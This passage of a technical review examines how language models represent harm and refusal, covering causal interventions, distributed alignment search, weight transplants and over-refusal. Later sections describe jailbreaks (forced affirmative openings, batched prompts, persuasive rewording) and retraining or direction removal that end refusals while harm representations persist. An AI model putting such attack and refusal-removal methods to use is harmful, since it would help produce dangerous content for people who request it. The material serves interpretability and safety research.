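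A complete swap also exactly reproduces the state for a real prompt. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost never does this. A partial swap may produce a state that no real prompt produces, even though each part comes from a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a disc of radius $r$ that contains all the natural states of one class. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Swapping single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the shape unless the shape is a box aligned with the axes. The toy model avoids the problem because its four states are the corners of such a box.

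An unnatural mixture does no damage if later layers ignore what is unnatural about it. If they respond only to the sign of the harm value, it doesn't matter that a swap has given a chemistry prompt a value that normally occurs only with computing prompts. But a mixture can also activate something that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one unit computes

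$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A, but only because the unit rises to 0.5. The effect depends on a unit that no natural state activates, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the direction controls the class.

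A swap can activate the same unit. Copying the second number of one class-A state into the other gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises the unit's value to 1. The output is still A, so someone who looked only at the output would not notice that the unit had activated.

Grant and colleagues also measured three methods on trained models: mean-difference vectors, reconstruction from sparse-autoencoder features, and swaps of learned subspaces. All three produced states that were further from the natural distribution than natural states were from each other. For the swaps, they reduced this distance without losing accuracy by penalising unnatural mixtures while searching for a subspace. They caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive.

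### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a whole network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about what happens inside a model. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network, makes the same swap in both, and checks whether the outputs agree. Each swap tests one prediction, and the share of swaps on which the outputs agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

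For the toy model, the algorithm could have a single variable, harm, and refuse whenever it is true. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source, including pairing a prompt with itself. If the researcher matches harm to the second number, the algorithm correctly predicts the model's output on all 16 swaps. If the researcher mistakenly matches it to the first number, the algorithm is still right on 8, because in half the pairs the two prompts are equally harmful and it correctly predicts no change. A score of 50% is therefore no evidence for the algorithm here.

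The right part to swap is harder to find when the network spreads a variable over several numbers. If we rotate the toy states by 45°, the harmful chemistry state becomes (2.12, 3.54), the harmful computing state becomes (−3.54, −2.12), and the model refuses if the second number exceeds the first. Copying the second number from the computing prompt into the chemistry prompt gives (2.12, −2.12). The model then answers, even though both prompts are harmful, because neither number represents harm by itself.

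Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for such cases. It learns a rotation $R$ and swaps part of the rotated state:

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

$D$ selects the dimensions to copy from the source, and $I - D$ selects those to keep from the base. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to swap, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

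Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The right answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another stores the first object and does everything else in the last step. Both solve the task perfectly, so only swapping internal states, not comparing answers, can show which one resembles the network. In the first layer, DAS scored up to 100% for the algorithm that checks each pair and about 50% for the one that stores the first object. Without a rotation, the best score for the algorithm that checks each pair was 73%. The researchers measured these scores on the data they used to fit the rotations.

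Their second experiment used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car", with a score of 100%. But a further search split it almost perfectly into two parts, each of which identified one of the words. A subspace found this way that seems to represent harm might likewise store the topic and the requested action separately, leaving later layers to combine them.

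### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Gradient descent searches for a subspace whose swap has the right effect, and the model may not ordinarily use the one it finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

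Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Let $x = 1$ stand for a harmful prompt and $x = -1$ for a harmless one. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves the third number unchanged. The harmful prompt's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1, just as it would if the input were the harmless prompt. The difference between the prompts along this direction came from the first number, but the swap also changed the second number, which overrode the third.

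Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the two-name sentence-completion task described earlier. They used DAS to find a direction in one feed-forward layer. Swapping activations along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although swapping the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. If the remainder normally carried the information, the effect should have barely changed, but it fell to 13.5%.

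They don't conclude that subspace swaps are useless. When they ran a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, most of its effect remained. It fell from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% reverses the average preference. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion.

They also concede that the label "dormant" is artificial in their three-number example, because rotating the hidden numbers can turn the supposedly illusory direction into the faithful one. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, so the distinction is less arbitrary there. A researcher who finds a refusal subspace inside one layer can run both of their checks by swapping the layer's whole activation and by discarding the ineffective part of the direction.

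### Maps flexible enough to fit almost anything

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

Two of the proof's assumptions help explain why. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer, so a flexible map can in effect identify the prompt from the state. Every layer must also have some state that leads to each possible output, so the map can select a state that produces the desired reply. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, as text is, and that the network computes its values in an order that can match the algorithm's steps.

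In experiments, flexible maps gave scores of 100% on the two-name task even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with pairs of objects, rotations had worked well in early layers and poorly in the last one. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the computation happened.

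One reply is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training, so it reflected what the model had learned. But this restriction assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. Rotations can also exploit random structure. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS scores rose above chance in a random network when its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

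A second reply is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and its states. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, their experimental scores came from held-out examples, so testing on more prompts of the same kind is not enough. For refusal, researchers could test the map on new topics and languages, and fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. A high score would mean little if the random copy scored just as high.

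### Swapping attention-head outputs to reverse refusals

The layer sweep in *Question, Then Affirm* was an interchange intervention on refusal, and it had large effects in late layers. Swapping single attention heads has had much weaker effects. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate task, such as translating a sentence, because the text mentions something sensitive.

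In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found that the hidden states in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. Prompts that the model wrongly refused lay within the cluster for their task, near prompts that it answered. A probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the earliest layers, but the two sets of prompts also differed in wording. They therefore swapped internal states between prompts to get causal evidence.

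The experiment used pairs of prompts in which the model refused one and answered the other. It copied one attention head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one. The three most effective heads, all in layers 29 and 30, each reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals (6.1%). None of the 15 heads in the comparison reversed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests.

Ten cases are too few to show that harmful refusals are harder to reverse. A head that reversed 6% of them in the long run would reverse none in a sample of ten slightly more than half the time.

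The low rate for over-refusals also doesn't show that these heads are irrelevant. Each swap left the other heads unchanged, and a head might make refusal less likely without changing the final reply. Maskey and colleagues suspect that many late heads contribute to refusal together, which fits their finding that steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 cut over-refusals from 55% to about 18%. They treat the swaps as a sign of distributed causal structure, not as precise estimates, and say that the experiments don't identify the responsible circuits. High flip rates also need careful interpretation. The next section describes a dramatic patching result on jailbreak prompts that was overturned by a control with harmless states.

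### Moving weights between models

Researchers can also swap weights between two models. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into base models with the same architecture, using one pair built on Qwen and one on Llama. For each test, they selected up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, so any refusal by the modified base model was likely due to the copied weights.

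They transplanted all the attention weights, all the feed-forward weights, or one block of four feed-forward layers at a time. The table shows refusals out of 30, and the last column adds up the refusals from the separate single-block transplants:

| Model pair and prompt set | All attention weights | All feed-forward weights | Sum over single feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 25 |
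| Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 47 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 |

Transplanting feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than transplanting attention weights did. On a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, the Qwen hybrid with transplanted feed-forward weights refused 61, and the one with transplanted attention weights refused 8. But these architectures have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the comparison also reflects how much of the model the researchers replaced. The feed-forward transplant also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the attention transplant made it refuse 2.

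The blocks' effects are not additive. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals on TwinPrompt when transplanted separately and 21 when transplanted together. Adding a block sometimes lowered the count. When Zong and colleagues added blocks one at a time, choosing the most helpful remaining block at each step, the Qwen hybrid reached 24 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. On the larger set, it fell from 64 out of 100 to 61.

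Chance could explain some of these declines, particularly the smaller one. Because the models' replies were partly random, choosing the best result at each step favours lucky ones, except at the last step, where there is only one option. The jump from 3 to 21 is too large for chance to explain.

The block covering layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, which Zong and colleagues take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. The evidence is weaker for SGXSTest, where five of the seven blocks in the Qwen pair tied at 3 refusals and every block in the Llama pair scored zero. The researchers broke ties by counting safe replies that were not explicit refusals.

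A version of the toy model shows how the effects of transplants can be non-additive. In the safety-trained version, an early layer writes harm into the second number, and the last step produces a refusal if that number is positive. In the base version, the early layer always writes 0 and the last step doesn't use the number. Transplanting only the early layer gives the base model the full harm geometry but doesn't make it refuse. Transplanting only the last step doesn't make it refuse either, because the second number is always 0. Transplanting both makes the model refuse every harmful prompt.

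Swapping states and swapping weights therefore test different things. A state swap changes a value during one run without changing the model's weights, so it can test whether the reply to that prompt depends on that value. A weight transplant changes how the model processes every prompt and token, and may alter many states at once. It also combines parts that were not trained together, so a useful block can fail because the surrounding layers give it unfamiliar inputs. Zong and colleagues say their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored but not how the model computes with it, and they plan to use activation patching within the blocks they identified.

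## Jailbreak prompts that stop refusal while the harm representation remains

Swaps and transplants change something inside the model and then test whether it refuses. Jailbreak prompts change the input instead, and when the refusal disappears, researchers check whether the harm representation has disappeared too. Often much of it remains, which could mean either that the model never used it to refuse or that the model did use it but something stronger outweighed it.

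### Harm at one token, refusal a few tokens later

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers gave each prompt two scores. The harm score comes from the state $h^l$ at the last token of the instruction, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\text{harm score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

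Here $\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}$ are the average states for harmful and harmless prompts at that token. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful average. The refusal score uses the same formula at the last token of the chat template, with averages for refused and accepted prompts.

The two scores are most informative when the model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. Llama-2 7B refused some harmless requests from a test set built around alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", and those requests had low harm scores. Many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive harm scores.

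The researchers also checked which group the accepted harmful prompts joined at each of the two token positions. These prompts came from partly different collections for the two positions, so some of the difference between positions may come from the prompts. The paired scores avoid this problem because each prompt has both scores.

The researchers computed a harm direction at the earlier instruction token and a refusal direction at the later template token. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because both directions came mainly from the same harmful prompts that it refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. The model could encode one distinction differently at the two tokens.

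The steering results were also inconclusive. In Llama-3 8B, adding the harm direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. Adding the harm direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The researchers suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to produce a refusal.

### A question that reverses the reply

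To tell the directions apart, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request more harmful would make the model's reply sound less like a refusal. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No".

A direction that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a direction that only pushes the model towards refusing should leave it at "No". Ordinary requests would not distinguish the two directions, because both would produce a refusal.

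The results mostly matched this prediction. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, where the right answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including those just before the answer. A strong push towards "No" at the end could have hidden a rise in perceived harm.

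They had tried adding the refusal direction only to the request's tokens, and in Qwen2 7B this had almost no effect on the answer. If the direction had made the request seem more harmful to the model, some answers should have changed to "Certainly". This result supports their view that the refusal direction does little to change the model's judgement of harm, although a test with both directions at the same tokens and the same strength would be fairer.

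### How much of the harm signal survives a jailbreak

The harm score can be used to check whether the harm representation remains when a jailbreak stops refusal. The table shows the share of successful jailbreak prompts that still had a positive harm score, for three kinds of jailbreak: text found by automated search and appended to the request, a ready-made template placed around the request, and persuasive rewording.

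| Model | Appended text | Ready-made frame | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Every prompt in the table stopped the model from refusing, but appended text almost never moved a prompt to the harmless side, while persuasive rewording often did. The shift under persuasion may be reasonable, since a persuasive version can present the request as education or prevention, and a reader might also judge it less harmful.

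A prompt can get a negative score even when the model represents its harm. On a separate set of texts from OpenAI, the Qwen2 score marked only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts as harmful, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from the same source to the harmful average, the range rose to 83–95%. The score partly measures how closely a prompt resembles the prompts used to compute the averages, so a harmful prompt with unfamiliar wording can score as harmless.

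The score averages over all layers, so it can stay positive even if the signal has disappeared from the layers that matter for refusing.

### Recognition and execution axes

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate harm from refusal without relying on token positions. They first found attention heads that matter for refusal and switched them off. A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts in this state gives the *recognition axis*. To get the *execution axis*, they measured how switching the heads off changes the states for harmful prompts and took away the change for harmless prompts. With averages in place of probes, the two axes are

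$$v_H \propto h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

$$v_R \propto \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmless}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The second subtraction removes whatever the switching off does to every prompt alike.

In three chat models, the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions in early layers, with a cosine of around −0.9. In deep layers, the cosine approached the value expected for random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflexive link between the axes in early layers that dissolves in later ones, and they think jailbreaks can exploit the separation.

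The opposition in early layers may come partly from the formula, which can be rearranged to show that $v_R$ is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts with the heads on, minus $v_H$, the same gap with the heads off. If switching the heads off only widened the gap without changing its direction, the cosine would be −1 even with no separate execution signal. As explained earlier, a near-right angle like the one in deep layers doesn't establish independence either.

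The interventions are more informative, and they don't all favour independence. Wu and colleagues added the recognition axis while each model responded to 100 ambiguous prompts, which could be read innocently or darkly:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that the model read as harmful | 42% | 74% | 96% |
| Share of those that it refused | 9.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% |

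In Mistral and Qwen, making the prompts seem harmful made the models refuse, as one would expect if refusal depends on recognizing harm. Only Llama fits the paper's title, because it usually wrote something darker and attached a warning. But many of these prompts asked for a story or a description, and a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a grim story.

In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the refusal heads switched off on harmful prompts and added the recognition axis at up to 20 times its basic strength. The replies became more explicit, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They present this as direct evidence that recognition and execution are separate. But the result would be the same if refusal depended entirely on recognition and the signal passed through those heads, because switching them off would block the signal however strong it was.

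### An attack that cannot change the prompt's states

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined a jailbreak that starts the model's reply with a short affirmative phrase and lets the model continue. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. They fell to between 0% and 5% in three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, to 24% in a model with 7 billion, and to 15% in one with 14 billion. Kwon read a sample of 48 non-refusing replies from the smallest Qwen model and found harmful material in 45, so gibberish doesn't explain the drop.

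This attack leaves the prompt's states exactly the same, because the forced opening comes after the prompt and later tokens cannot affect the states of earlier ones. All distances between prompts are therefore unchanged, and RSA and CKA between states with and without the attack both equal 1. Kwon calls this stability "structural, not a measurement", and it would also hold for a model with random weights.

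Kwon did find that the harm representation was strong before the attack. On ordinary prompts, a probe at the last prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.996 in the smallest Qwen model. So few refusals survived the attack that Kwon used the harmful requests without the attack as the refused group. The average probe score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered under attack and 0.966 for the refused group. The two groups are largely the same prompts, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

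Kwon also checked that the probe was detecting harm and not just alarming words. Harmful prompts with and without trigger words had almost identical probe scores (0.983 and 0.982), and the model refused all of them. SmolLM2, which refuses less readily, refused 66% of the prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, so the words had a small effect there.

This check led Kwon to withdraw the claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon had based the claim on a cosine of about 0.1 between the directions for harmful content and for refusing in deep layers, but the low cosine came largely from harmless prompts that the model refused because of their alarming words. The low cosines in the other two papers could have similar explanations.

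### What brought the refusals back

If the prompt still contains a strong harm signal, perhaps the attack works because that signal has too little influence on the reply. Kwon tested this by changing the states at the reply's own tokens while leaving the attack in place. The experiments below all used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused at most 7% of harmful requests under attack:

| Change to the states in the reply | Harmful requests refused | Control |
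|---|---|---|
| Harm direction added at layer 12 | 48% | 14%, random directions |
| Harm direction added at layer 8 | 33% | 16%, random directions |
| Harm direction from separate prompts added at layer 12 | 42% | 13%, random directions |
| Whole state at the start of the reply replaced with the harmful average | 100% | 100%, harmless average |
| Difference between refusing and complying runs added at layer 12 | 74% | 0%, random direction |

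Replacing the whole state with the average for harmful prompts restored every refusal. This is the most dramatic figure but the least meaningful, because the average for harmless prompts did the same, so the effect doesn't show that a representation of harm had returned. Either replacement broke the continuation from the forced opening, and the model then went back to refusing. It would help to test the same replacement on harmless requests. If the model still answered them, that would show that, when disrupted, it falls back on whatever it has encoded about the prompt.

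The harm direction passed its control. At layer 12 it restored 34 percentage points more refusals than random directions of equal length did on average (95% confidence interval 22 to 46 points), and it made the model refuse only 12% of harmless requests. But the 24 random directions Kwon tried restored anywhere from 0% to 60% of refusals, so at least one did better than the harm direction. Kwon also used a large push, scaled to the length of the layer's states, and a push half that size restored none.

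Where Kwon added the direction mattered as much as its strength. Adding it over the first half of the reply restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it over the whole reply. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at twice the strength. Adding it only to the tokens that the model had written itself, and not to the forced opening, restored at most 3%.

The last row of the table shows a larger and more specific effect. Kwon averaged the states early in replies where the model refused normally, subtracted the average state for replies under attack, and added the difference on 100 new prompts. Refusals rose to 74%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The result was similar for Phi-3-mini, which refused 69% of the time, compared with 2% when a random direction was added. But the refusing states came from tokens of actual refusals, so the difference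 may largely represent the process of writing a refusal. The result shows that this state can restore refusal, but it provides less evidence about whether harm in the prompt normally produces it.

### The same dependence in a model without safety training

Kwon then tested how the forced opening continues to affect the reply. At the start of the model's continuation, Kwon blocked attention from each new token to the opening, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input, the refusal rate was about 1%. On harmless requests, blocking attention to the opening raised refusals only from 0% to 4%, but there were just 24 requests, so 4% is a single refusal.

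Blocking attention to the opening also reduces harmful replies in base models, where it cannot be lifting a suppression of safety training because these models have had none. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left the share at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control.

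An affirmative opening therefore leads to an affirmative reply mostly because language models, with or without safety training, write text that follows from what is already there. Safety training affects where the probability goes when the opening's influence weakens. In the chat model, about 24% of the probability that moved away from the compliant continuation went to words that begin a refusal, compared with only 3% in the base model.

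Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and the main causal experiments cover two small chat models. One result did not carry over to a larger chat model with 7 billion parameters. Blocking attention to the opening did not raise that model's refusal rate (24% before, 20% after), although its replies contained less harmful material.

### Attacks that do move the geometry

Most jailbreaks change the prompt, so they can also change the internal states it produces in the model. In exploratory tests, Kwon found that role-play left the harm signal in place. The signal collapsed under encodings that the model could not decode, since a model can hardly represent the harm in a request without decoding it.

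A less obvious case is the batched prompt studied in *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which combines one harmful question with several unrelated harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful questions when they were asked alone and 55% when they were batched. The batched prompts also included instructions that discouraged refusal, so the increase isn't due to batching alone.

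As the batch grew, the state at the end of the input moved towards the region of harmless prompts, and its cosine with the refusal direction fell. To find out where the harm signal was lost, Kim and colleagues trained two probes on single prompts at layer 17. They then applied one at the last token of the harmful question and the other at the last token of the whole input:

| Questions in the batch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
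|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at the end of the input | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The probability was 0.91 at the harmful question. The harm representation therefore appears to survive the attack if a researcher measures only there, but appears to be removed if they measure only at the end. The harm score from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* would probably also suggest that the attack removes it, because the score uses the last token of the instruction, which in these prompts may belong to a harmless question.

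Both readings need qualification. The stability at the harmful question is again partly due to the architecture, since later questions can't affect the state there. The fall at the end doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the harm. Nine of the ten questions in the largest batch are harmless, and a probe trained on single prompts hasn't been trained to detect one harmful question in a mixture. A probe trained on batches might still detect it.

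The model could also fetch the information from the earlier token when it starts to write. Kim and colleagues found that it attended more to the harmful question in successful attacks than in failed ones. They conclude that the model recognises the harmful question but that this recognition fails to reach the state that governs refusal. That is plausible, but the probes only read the states. Testing it would require restoring the harm signal at the end of the input, with random directions as a control, and checking whether the refusals came back.

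### Unused, overridden or blocked

If a jailbreak stops refusal while the harm representation remains, that representation is not sufficient for refusal. Refusal may still depend on it, though. Testing for dependence means changing the representation while keeping the input the same, whereas these jailbreaks change the input and leave the representation the same.

A small change to the toy model shows how a cause can remain but lose its effect. Suppose the model refuses if its second number is greater than $p$, where $p$ is the pressure to comply that comes from the opening of the reply. Normally $p$ is 0. Suppose also that the second number now varies with the strength of the harm, and is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for three harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Without an attack, the model refuses all three harmful prompts. With $p = 3$ it refuses none of them, although their second numbers are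 unchanged, and the harm representation is then *overridden*.

At $p = 3$, the model refuses no prompts, so the strength of the harm signal doesn't predict refusal. At $p = 1.2$, the model refuses only the prompt with a harm signal of 1.5, so a stronger signal now predicts refusal.

Kwon's data have this pattern. With a less committal opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm probe predicted which requests the model refused with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. Predictions from prompt length and the number of alarming words were at or near chance (0.50 to 0.54).

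The evidence is modest. With so few prompts, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.76 for the layer 12 figure, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the other figure. A probe that could use the whole state, not only its harm content, reached about 0.85, which means that much of the difference between refused and answered requests lay outside the harm direction.

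Even a strong correlation would not show whether refusals depend on the harm representation. Suppose the toy model compares $p$ not with the second number but with another, unrecorded trace of the prompt that always has the same value. Its replies would be the same at every level of pressure as if it used the second number, but the second number would be unused, a by-product as defined earlier.

An attack might also disconnect the second number, which the model normally uses, from the last step. The number is then *blocked*. Adding 3 to the second number during the strong attack shows whether it is overridden. If it is, the model refuses all three prompts again and still answers harmless prompts, because their value rises only to 2. If the number is unused or blocked, adding 3 has no effect.

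Kwon came close to this test by adding the harm direction in the reply. Many refusals returned and most harmless requests still received answers, which looks like overriding. Blocking attention to the opening also suggests overriding, because the model then refused some harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones. Some information about harm in the prompt must therefore still have been affecting the reply, though it may not be the information the probe detects.

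Kwon reports that adding the harm direction at the prompt, where the representation is intact, had no effect. If the prompt's harm signal were only outweighed, strengthening it enough should have helped. The forced opening may block the path from the prompt to the reply, or the later layers may already have been getting as strong a signal from the prompt as they can use. But adding the direction at both the prompt and the reply restored 58% of refusals, ten points more than adding it to the reply alone, so the prompt's states were evidently not cut off altogether. Adding it at both also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests.

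Reducing the harm representation on harmful requests that a model would otherwise refuse is an easier way to test whether ordinary refusals depend on that representation than using a jailbreak. Wu and colleagues did this by subtracting the recognition axis on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Compliance rose from 44% to 98% in Mistral and from 18% to 94% in Qwen, which suggests that both models use something along that axis when they refuse. On a second set, Qwen's compliance rose only from 4% to 44%. Llama's compliance on JailbreakBench rose less, from 2% to 24%, so either the axis misses most of the harm information that Llama uses or Llama's refusals also depend on something else.

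## Retrained and edited models that keep the geometry and lose refusal

A jailbreak prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but retraining can change both the hidden states and the weights that act on them. A retrained model might therefore keep its harm representation but stop using it to refuse. The toy model did this when its last step changed while its states stayed the same. Researchers can look for real cases by comparing the similarity structure of a model that has lost its refusals with that of the original.

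### Three ways of losing refusal

Kabir and Tiganj made this comparison in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made three altered versions of each chat model, one by rewarding it for harmful replies, one by training it on examples of such replies, and one by removing a refusal direction from its weights. All six altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmful compliance on two sets of requests.

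They then computed CKA and RSA between each altered model and its original, layer by layer. In both families, the reward-trained model was closest to the original on both measures, and the example-trained model was furthest. The reward-trained models differed from the originals mainly in later layers. The direction-removed Qwen model also differed mainly in later layers, but by more, while the direction-removed Llama model began to differ at a much earlier layer.

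However, the main comparison used only harmful prompts, so it couldn't show whether their states were still separate from those of harmless prompts. In the toy model, the two harmful prompts have the states (4, 1) and (−4, 1). Changing both second numbers to −1 ends the refusals but leaves the distance between the two states at 8 and their cosine unchanged.

Kabir and Tiganj measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless states along the original refusal direction, as a share of that distance in the original model. The reward-trained models kept much more of it than the example-trained ones, and the direction-removed models kept almost none. The reward-trained models had therefore stopped refusing while keeping a good part of the harm geometry. A screen that uses only hidden states, such as the Refusal Alignment Score, could overrate models like these.

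It is less certain that reward training generally preserves geometry better than training on examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was a hundred times as high for the example-trained models. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the drift. They also trained each model only once, and they say CKA and RSA are descriptive measures that can't establish whether a safety representation has survived.

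Even the reward-trained models had changed in a consistent way. The researchers trained more models, each on a single category of harm such as privacy or violence, and these models resembled one another more than they resembled the original. This shared change may have ended their refusals, or it may reflect a style of reply that this kind of training produces regardless of category.

### Harm judgements and safety reminders

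Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the altered models still recognised harm by asking them to rate harmful requests without answering them. The models rated how far each request violated a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The reward-trained models gave much the same ratings as the originals. The example-trained models' ratings collapsed. The direction-removed models' ratings fell somewhat in Qwen and stayed near the original level in Llama.

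The reward-trained models could therefore use information about harm to answer a question about it, but this information no longer made them refuse. A further experiment tested whether a reminder would bring the refusals back. Before each harmful request, the researchers told the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether it should refuse. The table gives the harmfulness of the replies with and without this reminder, along with two other results that help in interpreting it:

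| Model | Harmfulness without and with the reminder (1 to 5) | Compliance on other harmful requests | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen original | – | 23.6% | 68.9 |
| Qwen reward-trained | 5.0 → 1.0 | 74.4% | 66.8 |
| Qwen example-trained | 4.8 → 4.1 | 67.3% | 24.9 |
| Qwen direction-removed | Moderate fall | 68.7% | 69.5 |
| Llama original | – | 23.3% | 60.3 |
| Llama reward-trained | 5.0 → 2.7 | 80.7% | 60.9 |
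| Llama example-trained | 4.9 → 2.5 | 46.0% | 23.6 |
| Llama direction-removed | Larger fall than in Qwen | 77.6% | 60.9 |

In Qwen, the reminder almost eliminated harmful replies from the reward-trained model and had little effect on the example-trained one. Kabir and Tiganj draw the same contrast for both families, but the Llama figures don't support it, because the score fell by 2.3 points in the reward-trained model and by 2.4 in the example-trained one.

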